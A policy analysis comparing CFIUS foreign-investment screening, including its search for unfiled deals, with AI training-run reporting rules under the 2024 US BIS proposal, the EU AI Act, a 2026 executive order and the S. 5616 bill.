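The delay matters most for minority stakes, which CFIUS can ordinarily review only if the business works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. If an AI start-up has no listed technology and falls into neither of the other categories, a foreign investor can take a small stake, join its board and read its technical files. CFIUS would normally have no power to intervene, even if its staff discovered the deal. Small stakes in young technology companies were among the deals that Congress most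 wanted CFIUS to examine.

An AI notification law could limit this problem by setting its own trigger, which would apply until the specialists produced a list. It could also let the responsible office add a technology temporarily without waiting for other countries to agree. The expired control on image-analysis software shows that a temporary listing needs a plan in case they never do.

The United Kingdom's investment screening law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, requires a buyer to notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company that does certain work in a listed sector. The list that took effect in January 2022 had 17 sectors, including artificial intelligence. The duty applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones, and does not depend on export licences. Buyers need approval before they complete the deal. The AI entry covered only companies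 working on AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A company developing a general-purpose language model could have been unsure whether it was included. In 2025 the government consulted on changes to the list, including the AI entry.

### Who checks the classification

The American test also depends on companies classifying their own products correctly. For some encryption products, the company's own classification is enough to qualify for the licence exception, which removes the duty to file. For more sensitive encryption products, the company must first send BIS a classification request and wait 30 days, which gives the government a chance to check the cases where a mistake would matter more.

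In 2025 the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, whose scientists, engineers and data specialists can examine what a product does, how easily someone could transfer it and what a buyer would learn from it. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis expects CFIUS to become better at checking the parties' descriptions of their technology. But the office can examine only deals that CFIUS knows about. A company that wrongly decides its product is not export-controlled may never file, and its mistake will then go unnoticed unless officials find the deal some other way.

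Published figures do not show how often this happens. In 2025 CFIUS reviewed 166 deals involving critical technology companies, and eight of the investors were Chinese, down from 16 the year before. Chinese investors may have lost interest in such companies or expected to be refused, but some may also have not filed because they relied on a mistaken classification. The 166 deals include voluntary filings, so the total does not show how often the trigger applied.

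Kirkland & Ellis advises parties that decide not to file to keep records supporting their decision. An AI notification law could require this of developers whose models come close to the reporting threshold. A developer would record its calculation before starting a training run, and officials who later learned of the run could check whether the developer had made an honest mistake.

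## How the Treasury looks for deals that nobody filed

If a company misclassifies its technology, or classifies it correctly and still doesn't file, CFIUS has to find the deal itself. According to *Nowhere to Hide*, an account of the Treasury's search team by the law firm Winston & Strawn, parties could once be confident of hiding a deal just by not filing. FIRRMA ordered a search for unfiled deals and let the Treasury run it centrally.

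Since 2020, the Treasury has had staff dedicated to finding unfiled deals. They now form the Office of Non-Notified Detection & Response, one of six offices described in CFIUS's *OIS Leadership Structure*. The office looks for all non-notified transactions, which are deals within the committee's jurisdiction that the parties did not file, whether or not they had to. It also investigates parties who may have broken the duty to declare. CFIUS mentions hiring in every annual report but gives no headcount for the team, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change in the team's results reflects a change in effort.

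### Where the leads come from

CFIUS says its leads on unfiled deals in 2025 came from other government agencies, the public, classified reporting, the media, self-disclosures by companies, notifications from Congress, commercial databases and other sources. A law firm's guide on JD Supra also lists press releases and the disclosures that listed companies must make to investors. Anyone can send a tip by e-mail or through a form on the committee's website. Classified reporting and self-disclosures first appeared on the committee's published list of sources for 2023, although officials may have used both earlier.

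Each source is better for finding some deals than others. Databases and news reports work best for deals that someone had a reason to announce. Agencies are most likely to notice a change of owner at a company they buy from or regulate. A tip has to come from someone who knows about the deal, suspects a security problem and has heard of CFIUS. The committee recognised this last difficulty in its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2020, which suggested making its tip mailbox better known.

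A small private stake in a start-up is probably the hardest deal to find. The parties may never announce it, the start-up may not sell to the government, and the few people who know the terms usually want the investment to go ahead.

### From a lead to a filing

Officials first ask whether CFIUS might have jurisdiction over a deal and whether the deal might raise national security concerns. They drop the great majority of leads at this stage. They investigate some of the rest more closely, and the Treasury then decides which of those justify an official inquiry.

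The company usually learns of the inquiry when a Treasury official e-mails its senior staff. To decide whether the committee has jurisdiction, officials need to know who owns the investor, what the American business does, and what rights the investor received and when. The answers may end the inquiry. An investor with a 5 percent stake, no board seat and no access to technical information, for example, may be outside the committee's jurisdiction.

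Until late 2024, the regulations on unfiled deals provided only for questions about jurisdiction. A Treasury rule issued in November 2024, in force since 26 December, also lets officials demand information on whether a deal may raise national security considerations and whether the parties had to declare it. The same rule widened the committee's power to subpoena information, including from people outside the deal, and raised the maximum fines.

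Suppose a Singaporean fund has bought 8 percent of a drone software company and taken a seat on its board. Under the old rule, officials could ask about the seat and the software, because both help determine whether they have jurisdiction. Under the new rule, they can also ask who the fund's other business partners are, what the fund has already learned from the company, and whether exporting the software to the fund would have required a licence. Previously, they might have had to rely on the company to answer such questions voluntarily, or get the deal into a formal review before asking them.

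A regulator enforcing an AI reporting law would need similar powers. If it discovered an unreported training run, it would want to know how large the run was, what the model could do, and whether the developer should have reported it. If it could ask only about size, it would learn whether the law applied but not whether the case was worth pursuing.

Answering an inquiry can be expensive for a small company. Some inquiries have concerned venture capital investments of less than $1 million, where responding can be a significant part of the deal's total cost. The 30-day and 45-day limits apply only once the parties have filed, so they do not limit how long these inquiries take.

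If officials conclude that CFIUS has jurisdiction and that the deal may raise security concerns, they ask the parties to file. The case then proceeds like any other. Some parties file as soon as officials contact them, without waiting for a request.

The parties can refuse to file, but any CFIUS member agency may then start a review itself, according to the committee's annual report for 2024. The agency must have reason to believe that the deal, whether pending or completed, is within CFIUS's jurisdiction and may raise security concerns. Refusing therefore gains the parties little, and filing at least lets them present the deal in their own words.

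### A crypto mine beside a missile base

In June 2022 MineOne, a Chinese-owned company, bought about 12 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and did not tell CFIUS. The land was within a mile of Warren Air Force Base, which houses Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles. MineOne then prepared the site for cryptocurrency mining, in which large numbers of specialised computers perform calculations to earn digital currency.

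According to the order President Biden signed on 13 May 2024, a member of the public sent a tip to CFIUS, and the parties filed only after the committee's non-notified team had investigated. CFIUS identified security risks related to how close the site was to the base. Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land and remove its equipment.

The presidential order does not give the date of the tip, but officials must have received it considerably before the order was issued, 23 months after the purchase. They first had to follow up the tip, obtain a filing and examine it, and a full review, investigation and presidential decision can take 105 days. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *Biden Blocks Chinese-Owned Crypto Mining Company from Owning Real Property in Wyoming* (2024) is therefore wrong to place the tip about two years after the purchase.

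MineOne may also have failed to give CFIUS the information it needed. The law firm Paul, Weiss infers this in *President Biden Orders Chinese Crypto Company to Divest Real Estate* from a comment by Paul Rosen, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, that CFIUS expects "complete, accurate, and timely information". If so, the case shows why officials need ways to check what a company tells them even after they have found its unfiled deal.

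MineOne had no duty to file, because the compulsory rules cover investments in certain American businesses and MineOne had bought land. The government could act without a compulsory filing because FIRRMA had extended the committee's jurisdiction to bare land near sensitive sites, the Treasury had staff to follow up a tip, and the President could order a sale.

The case also gives reason to doubt that the search works well. The site was next to a nuclear missile base, an obvious place to check, and land sales normally leave a public record. Yet the lead came from a member of the public. An unfiled deal involving a few engineers and a software licence would have been much harder to notice.

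### Cases where the deal was easier to see than the risk

The Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, in 2017. The press covered the deal, but ByteDance did not file it with CFIUS. ByteDance merged the app into TikTok the following year. CFIUS took up the purchase in 2019, after TikTok had grown enormously and members of Congress had begun asking about it. President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest in August 2020.

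The deal was publicly known, but it became more important as the app gained users and officials grew more worried about foreign access to Americans' personal data. A deal that looks harmless when first screened may no longer look harmless two years later, so there is a good case for keeping records of rejected leads and returning to some of them. The same would be true of AI models, since users and researchers often discover new abilities after release.

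Two later orders also undid completed purchases. The 2025 order required Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems. In January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up the chip business it had bought from the American manufacturer Emcore in 2024. HieFo had paid only about $3 million, so a search focused on expensive deals could easily have missed the purchase.

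The dates of these purchases and orders do not show when officials first heard about the deals or from whom, so neither case can be credited to a particular source the way MineOne can be credited to a tip. Presidential orders are also a poor sample of what the search finds, because they are rare and involve cases in which no agreement was possible. The committee says that deals found by the search are often among its most complicated, and in its reports for 2022 and 2023 it added that they often need conditions. It publishes few details of those outcomes, partly because the law requires it to keep the parties' information confidential.

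### Six years of figures

In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of potential non-notified transactions. It investigated 90 of them to decide which deserved an official inquiry, and the Treasury opened 62 inquiries. The committee asked for a filing in nine cases. In two others, the parties filed after officials contacted them but before any formal request.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, officials investigated at most 4.5 percent of the potential deals and requested filings for less than 0.5 percent.

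The table gives the figures from the annual reports since 2020. A dash means that CFIUS did not report the number.

| Year | Investigated before an inquiry | "Put forward" to the committee | Official inquiries opened | Filings requested | Filed after contact, before a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 117 | – | 17 | – |
| 2021 | – | 135 | – | 8 | – |
| 2022 | – | 84 | – | 11, plus 8 from earlier years | – |
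| 2023 | – | – | 60 | 13 | 3 |
| 2024 | 98 | – | 76 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 | 90 | – | 62 | 9 | 2 |

Until 2023, CFIUS's main category covered deals that staff had "put forward to the Committee for consideration". The *Annual Report to Congress* for 2023 instead counts inquiries that the Treasury opened. The two groups may overlap heavily, but CFIUS has not said that they are the same, so the fall from 84 to 60 may partly reflect the new definition.

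Lawyers have nevertheless treated the figures as one series. Cleary's *CFIUS Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2025) compares 84 inquiries in 2022 with 60 in 2023 and 76 in 2024, and calculates that 13, 21 and 16 percent of them led to a request for a filing. The rate appears to jump from 2022 to 2023 only because the 2022 figure omits eight requests. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2022 lists 11 requests for deals identified that year and eight for deals identified earlier. All 19 equal 23 percent of the 84 deals, slightly more than the 2023 rate.

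The 2023 report doesn't show whether all 13 of its requests arose from that year's 60 inquiries, and the 2024 and 2025 reports don't show this for their requests either. An inquiry opened in November could easily produce a request in February, so dividing a year's requests by its inquiries gives only a rough idea of how often an inquiry leads to a filing.

When the Treasury first had staff to search for unfiled deals, it looked at purchases from before FIRRMA that had not been examined. CFIUS estimated that these older deals made up about 80 percent of its work on unfiled deals in 2020, 26 percent in 2021 and less than 1 percent in 2022. Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Releases Annual Report for 2022* (2023) suggests that clearing this backlog may explain some of the drop from 135 deals to 84.

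A rough calculation supports that. If the share of work matches the share of deals, about 35 of the 135 deals in 2021 came from before FIRRMA, and almost none of the 84 in 2022 did. The shrinking backlog would then account for about 35 of the drop of 51 deals. By the same method, the number of newer deals went from about 23 in 2020 to 100 in 2021 and 83 in 2022. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2021 records only eight requests for filings, the lowest figure in the table, so officials considered far more of the newer deals than in 2020 without asking for more filings.

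CFIUS states in its reports for 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024 that in "most instances" where it asks for more information about a deal, the parties respond by filing a notice. The 2024 figures do not fit this, since they show only 17 filings or requests against 76 inquiries, even counting the five early filings. Unless most inquiries involve no questions to the parties, the statement probably dates from a time when officials contacted fewer companies and had stronger suspicions about each.

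### What a low number of requests can mean

Debevoise's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report in Context* (2025) took the 2024 rise in inquiries as a sign that CFIUS was still putting resources into the search. Inquiries fell again in 2025, from 76 to 62, and requests for filings fell from 12 to nine. The autumn government shutdown may have slowed referrals from other agencies, although the Treasury's CFIUS staff could keep working. CFIUS calls its approach "targeted", which would be consistent with opening fewer but better chosen inquiries.

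The published figures are consistent with several explanations. Nine requests could mean that nearly everyone with a worrying deal files it, that officials miss most of the worrying deals that nobody files, or that they find them but pursue only the most serious. If nine unfiled deals deserved a filing in 2025 and the team found them all, the published numbers would be the same as if 300 had deserved one and the team had found only nine, or 3 percent.

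More requests would be equally hard to interpret. If the Treasury doubled its staff and requests rose from nine to 18, the extra requests might come from better searching, from more investors avoiding CFIUS, or from officials asking for filings in weaker cases.

The annual reports give some evidence of how thoroughly CFIUS finds the deals it is meant to examine. They include a study, required by Congress, of investment from countries that boycott Israel or do not ban terrorist organisations. For this study, CFIUS uses its own records and Refinitiv, a commercial database, to list purchases of at least 10 percent of an American company. It found 15 for 2024, from Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Officials had reviewed each one after a filing or examined it through the procedures for unfiled deals. The same was true of all 101 purchases in the 2020 study.

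For investors from these few countries, officials seem to check every large purchase that reaches their lists. But this result mainly covers the deals that are easiest to find. The study cannot detect a purchase missing from both the database and the government's own records. It also leaves out stakes known to be below 10 percent, although a much smaller stake can give CFIUS jurisdiction if it comes with a board seat or access to technical information.

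CFIUS could estimate how many deals it misses by comparing its sources. Suppose databases reveal 60 deals that deserve a filing and tips reveal 20, with 15 deals in both groups. Databases have revealed 15 of the 20 deals known from tips, or three quarters. If they reveal the same proportion of all deals that deserve a filing, the total is 60 ÷ 0.75, or 80. The two sources together have revealed 65 different deals, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

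Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations, and it works only if the sources are independent. A newspaper story that prompts both a tip and a database entry would increase the overlap and make the search look more thorough than it is. The estimate would miss deals that the parties had deliberately concealed from every source. With only about ten requests a year, it would also be very uncertain, so CFIUS would need to combine several years of data.

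Officials could also fully examine a random sample of the leads they dropped at first screening. If a sample of 200 contained no deal that warranted a filing, the screening would look sound. If it contained four, the thousands of leads dropped each year might include dozens more. This check would test the screeners' judgement, while the comparison of sources would test whether deals reach them at all. An AI regulator could plan for both checks from the start by recording the source of every lead and, if it is dropped, the reason.

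### A search that mostly supports voluntary filing

Most of the deals that officials examine probably never had to be declared. This is close to certain for 2020, because about 80 percent of the work concerned deals from before FIRRMA, when declaring a deal was voluntary. The compulsory categories are still narrow compared with everything CFIUS may review. In 2025, the committee identified thousands of potential unfiled deals but formally found two failures to make a compulsory filing.

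Much of the search's effect therefore comes from maintaining the threat of later intervention, which gives the safe harbour its value. An article on the legal news site Mondaq calls the system voluntary "but supported by mandatory tools". CFIUS encourages companies in doubt to come forward before closing.

The search can work even if investors do not know the true chance of discovery. They know that the Treasury has a team that follows up tips, and that the President has ordered sales years after deals closed. A few well-publicised cases may influence behaviour more than one would expect from the nine requests.

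The statistics would not show deterrence as a success for the search, because they count a company that files for fear of discovery as an ordinary voluntary filer. If companies feared the search more, requests for unfiled deals might fall while voluntary filings rose. But voluntary filings also depend on the number of foreign investments, the state of the economy and relations with China, so a rise would not prove that the search had caused it.

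A government could use one team in the same way for AI if it required reports on the largest training runs and let developers report smaller ones in return for some assurance. As with declarations, it would need to publish separate results for compulsory and voluntary cases. The nine requests that CFIUS made in 2025 may include both kinds, but only those about deals that the parties had to declare are evidence about compliance with the compulsory rules. The Treasury could publish separate counts with little extra work, because the office that requests the filings also investigates whether the parties had to declare.

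## Rules that require developers to report large training runs

The United States began collecting information about large training runs in January 2024, under an order that ended a year later. The European Union has required developers to report such runs since August 2025, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that don't. Neither government required developers to wait for a response before they started training.

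### The American duty and how it ended

In Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The term covered large, broadly useful models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

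Commerce gave the work to BIS, its export control bureau. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information about industries that support national defence, though lawyers disputed whether the act allowed this use. On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By September it had initial answers from major AI developers and computing providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024). The act generally forbids the government to publish such answers, so outsiders know little about what officials learned.

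A survey reaches only the companies that officials already know about. BIS's proposed rule of September 2024 would have replaced the survey with a standing duty to report every quarter. Companies would have had to work out for themselves whether the rule covered them, as the parties to a foreign investment do.

BIS took public comments until 11 October 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule had relied partly on that order for its legal basis. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal that Commerce has not finalised. The duty to declare foreign investments is harder to remove because Congress put it in a statute,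 which a president cannot revoke.

### What developers would have told Commerce

The proposed rule applied to any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The run in the earlier example, with ten thousand chips working for 100 days, would use about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the rule would not have covered it. Those chips would need about 289 days to reach the threshold. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and BIS planned to cover these models in a separate survey.

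A computing cluster counted if its machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second and it could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that limit would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Real training is slower, but anyone with such a cluster could have completed a reportable run within weeks. Officials would therefore have learned from cluster reports who could do large runs, including companies that had not yet planned one.

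BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that the rule would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is a small burden for a company that can afford a run of this size.

Each company would first have e-mailed BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October, listing any reportable runs or clusters it planned for the following six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to complete and resubmit any incomplete answers, and seven days to answer requests for clarification. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

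The questions had to cover training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers. BIS would also have asked who owned and held the model's weights and how the company secured them. For finished models, it wanted the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things or expose its flaws. It was interested in whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or help non-state groups obtain biological weapons. BIS could add other questions about safety, reliability or national security.

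This timetable would have worked well for runs planned far ahead. If a company planned a run at least six months in advance, BIS would have heard about it between three and six months before it began. The timetable would have worked less well for runs that began soon after the company decided on them. If a company had decided on 16 April to begin a 100-day run at once, its next report would have been due on 15 July, when the run was 90 days old. Even if BIS had sent questions that same day, the company could have waited until 14 August to answer, almost three weeks after training ended.

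### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act puts its reporting duty on "providers", which are companies or other bodies that develop a general-purpose AI model and place it on the EU market, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The law presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore presents systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could have serious effects across the EU's market or society. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can change it without new legislation.

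The European Commission's online text of *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will do so.

In the 100-day example, the run would pass 10²⁵ operations on day 29. If the deadline depended only on reaching the threshold, the developer could wait until day 43 to file the notification. But a developer that has reserved ten thousand chips for 100 days already knows it will exceed the threshold, so the two-week notification period can begin before training does.

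The European Commission explains how it interprets the AI Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It expects providers to estimate their training compute before they start the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they should keep checking during training. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. However, the AI Act itself includes the argument that providers can know in advance whether they will reach the threshold, because they allocate computing resources before training begins.

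Besides the main run, providers must include in the estimate later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. Providers do not have to count safety tests, failed experiments, or the training of a larger model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one.

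The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 percent. A developer might therefore estimate 9 × 10²⁴ operations, decide that it need not notify yet, and then use 1.17 × 10²⁵. The duty to keep checking is meant to catch such cases before the model reaches the market.

The notification can be very short. It should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explain how the provider arrived at it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers send it through EU SEND, a secure online system. They use the same system for later documents, including reports of serious incidents and the longer reports on a model's risks that signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice submit.

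The duty applies to providers, so it depends on a plan to supply the model in the EU. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. A developer that trained a very large model only for its own researchers could therefore argue that it had nothing to notify. The American proposal, by contrast, covered training runs by people and companies in the United States, whatever they meant to do with the model.

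### How a provider can contest the classification

A provider that crosses the threshold can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risk. The most direct way to do this is to show that the model will not match the most advanced ones. If training has not finished, the provider can use forecasts of the model's scores on standard tests. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, size, training data and expected use of outside tools.

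The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. It will not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a powerful model from the category because, in its view, the model still presents the risks and the safeguards are part of how the provider must manage them.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and allow a response. The Commission must give reasons in its final decision. If it accepts the arguments, the model is no longer in the category, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

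Providers thus get a reasoned ruling on whether the rules apply to them, which CFIUS refuses to give investors. They may wait longer for it, since Article 52 sets no deadline. Their duties continue in the meantime, so providers cannot postpone them by contesting the classification.

The exception procedure will probably matter more as models improve. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises over time while the threshold stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission changes it. In late 2026, a model could cross the threshold and still be well behind the leaders, which would give its developer a good case for an exception.

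The Commission can also put a model in the category based on other criteria in the law, even if the model was trained with less compute. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and it must give new reasons.

### What the EU can enforce in late 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers that were training or planning a model above the threshold on that date, and meant to release it later, had two weeks to notify. The Commission could not punish failures to notify until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now fine companies that had still not complied by then.

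Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This exception may be wider than it looks, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on the same pre-training run, including later updates, as one model. A company that released a model in July 2025 could therefore keep improving it for two years before the duties applied, as long as it did not start again with a new pre-training run.

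The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and parts of it will not apply until 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The text still included the duty to notify on 27 July 2026.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, has mostly worked through discussion. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, officials call "technical compliance dialogues" their preferred first step and say they would continue or intensify them after August 2026. But the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026)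 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

It is much less clear how many models or providers have been through the process. The law requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to protection for trade secrets. But in its account of the duty's first year, the Commission says only that the AI Office "received information" from providers and gives no number. The count is evidently not zero, because Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions in August, so the office must have been able to identify them.

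Even a complete list would not show which providers had notified on time, how many had notified before training began, or how many had successfully contested the classification. CFIUS publishes the number of declarations each year and their outcomes, so outsiders can at least debate what the figures mean. The Commission could publish similar totals without naming any unreleased model.

### Compared with a CFIUS declaration

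| | CFIUS declaration | US proposal of 2024 | EU notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | At least 30 days before the deal completes | Every quarter, covering the next six months | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it |
| Content | 24 items about the deal, the buyer and the American business | A list of planned runs and clusters, then answers to questions | Estimated training compute and how the provider calculated it |
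| Duty to wait | 30 days, unless the committee answers sooner | None | None |
| Decision at the end | Clearance, a request for a notice, no conclusion, or a review | None | A ruling on the model's classification if the provider contests it |

The European deadline is the hardest to check because the two weeks can begin when a provider knows that it will cross the threshold, and outsiders may have trouble establishing when that was. A company could keep its plans provisional until just before training and notify when the run was almost two weeks old. Records of chip orders and reservations would help officials show that it had known earlier. The other deadlines are easier to check because a contract shows when a deal will close, and anyone can see when a quarterly date has passed.

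CFIUS asks for nearly everything on one form. A developer can only guess beforehand what its model will be able to do, so it makes sense that both AI rules spread their questions out. BIS would have asked first for the plan and later for details, with quarterly updates. The EU asks for one number first and relies on further documents and discussions once it knows about the model.

Neither rule gave officials the power to delay or forbid a training run. Under the American proposal, a developer could have reported in April that it would start a run in June and that it expected the model to be good at designing biological weapons. BIS could have asked more questions, but it could not have used the rule to delay the run. BIS said the reports were mainly meant to help the government judge whether defence manufacturers would have safe and reliable AI, and whether to support AI development.

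The EU's notification has more consequences, because a provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks and keep the model secure. The Commission considers these duties to apply throughout the model's life, starting with the large pre-training run. But the provider does not need permission to begin that run, and the Commission's ruling on a contested classification determines only which duties apply.

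The Commission has some leverage over a provider during training. It can restrict a model's supply in the EU, order its withdrawal, or require measures to reduce risks. A developer that wants European customers therefore has a reason to listen if officials raise a concern early, much as investors bargain with CFIUS because the President could block their deal. This leverage is weaker against dangers that arise before release. Thieves could steal the weights during training, or the company could use the model harmfully internally, and losing access to the European market later would not undo either.

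A waiting period for training would be costly if it left expensive chips idle, and a 30-day wait is almost a third of the length of the example run. But developers could avoid most of that cost by reporting early. Under BIS's timetable, a developer planning a run six months ahead would have had to report it at least three months before it started. That would have left time for the company to spend 30 days answering questions and officials another 30 assessing the answers. Only runs planned at short notice would have been delayed, and a law could allow faster review for those.

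The harder problem is how officials would use the waiting period. CFIUS can examine the actual buyer and business during its 30 days. Before a training run, an AI office would have a compute estimate, a security plan and perhaps a forecast of test scores. It could reasonably tell a developer to protect its weights better before starting, but it would have much less evidence for deciding whether the finished model would be too dangerous to release.

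## Telling the US government before a model is released

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary system for reviewing new AI models. It invites developers to give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it more widely, and it rules out mandatory licensing. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would compel developers to do more, and some states already have reporting laws. Some of these rules would not require developers to tell officials about a model before its release, and some would give officials no power to stop it.

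### A voluntary review

The order resembles CFIUS before 2018, when companies could choose whether to report a deal. A news report on ArcaMax says the order establishes voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The 30 days also happen to match the time CFIUS has to assess a declaration.

However, a developer that declines a review under the order can still release its model, so the government cannot offer an equivalent of the CFIUS safe harbour in return for cooperation.

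Developers may have other reasons to take part. Government specialists have information about nuclear weapons that private companies are not legally allowed to have, so they can run tests that the companies cannot. A developer that sells to federal agencies also has reason to stay on good terms with them. These incentives are weakest for a developer that has no government customers and expects the tests to go badly.

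Unlike CFIUS, officials don't need a search team to find out that a developer has skipped the review, because a company that launches an AI product wants people to know about it. But they find out only on the day of release, which is too late if the developer has published the weights.

The government has classified the threshold for which models it wants to see. A developer without access to the threshold has to wait for officials to contact it, as with the BIS survey of 2024. That would work less well for newcomers, or for foreign companies that release models in the United States, than for the large companies officials already know.

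The government also has not published the framework for the reviews, so outsiders cannot check what officials look for or how they respond to a worrying result. A voluntary Joint Commitment followed in September 2026.

The system may be less voluntary by the end of the year than the order suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a Senate proposal to require government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the SI Force, a White House task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline suggests that hiring them is not optional.

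This evidence is still thin. The remark about approval is a single clause that gives no example of a model that officials held back, and the deadline is for audits, not releases. In mid-September, a coalition of advocacy groups still called developers' commitments "ultimately only voluntary" in a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Practice could have changed between September and December, or developers could be doing what officials ask because they want to avoid a stricter law.

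If developers now wait for informal approval, they have fewer protections than a company that files with CFIUS. The law sets deadlines for CFIUS and limits the grounds on which the President can block a deal. A developer waiting for approval under an unpublished framework would not know how long the wait could last or what it had to prove. Compulsory review could therefore give developers some certainty that the voluntary system lacks, though it would take away their right to refuse review.

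### Notification before deployment

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill that resembled CFIUS much more closely. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Its sponsors came from both parties, but the bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

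The bill does not mention CFIUS, but the office would have worked with eight other bodies, including the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, BIS and the National Security Agency. Each would have had to lend it at least one employee for at least a year. An under secretary with national security experience would have run the office, and the bill authorised $50 million for it.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear and radioactive materials, or cyber capabilities. Anyone seeking to deploy such a model would first have had to test it using an evaluation the office designed, then send the office a written notification with the results.

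The office could then have started a review, but it would not have had to. In a review, officials would have compared the results with a standard set of criteria and decided whether the developer had done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. They could have asked for any further material they considered necessary. They would have had 90 days from accepting the notification to finish the review, and another five days to tell the developer the result.

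If they found that the model still posed too great a risk to national security, the under secretary could have prohibited its deployment. The developer would have received an explanation and could then have fixed the problem and asked for a second review, also limited to 90 days. It could also have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have had 90 days to decide.

S. 5616 did not expressly require developers to wait for a government review before deploying a model. It barred deployment only after the under secretary had prohibited it. A developer could have notified the government and released the model the next day, while officials were still deciding whether to review it. If the developer had published the weights, a later prohibition would have achieved little.

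The Secretary of Commerce could probably have closed this gap, because the bill allowed regulations setting timelines for the developers' duties. A rule requiring notification at least 95 days before deployment would have covered the full review. Developers still could not have been sure of the timing, because the 90 days, like the CFIUS assessment period, began only when officials accepted the filing.

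The bill's definitions also covered a model only if it was "accessible to users in the United States", yet the duty to notify applied before the developer gave anyone outside the company access. A developer could therefore have argued that an unreleased model was not covered. A court might well have rejected that argument because it would have defeated the bill's purpose, but Congress could have avoided the dispute by writing "will be accessible".

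"Deploy" was also a broad term. It included providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, with no exception for testing. A developer that wanted an independent laboratory to test a model for dangerous abilities might therefore have had to notify the government before giving the laboratory access. But the developer's own staff could have used the model for months without triggering the duty to notify.

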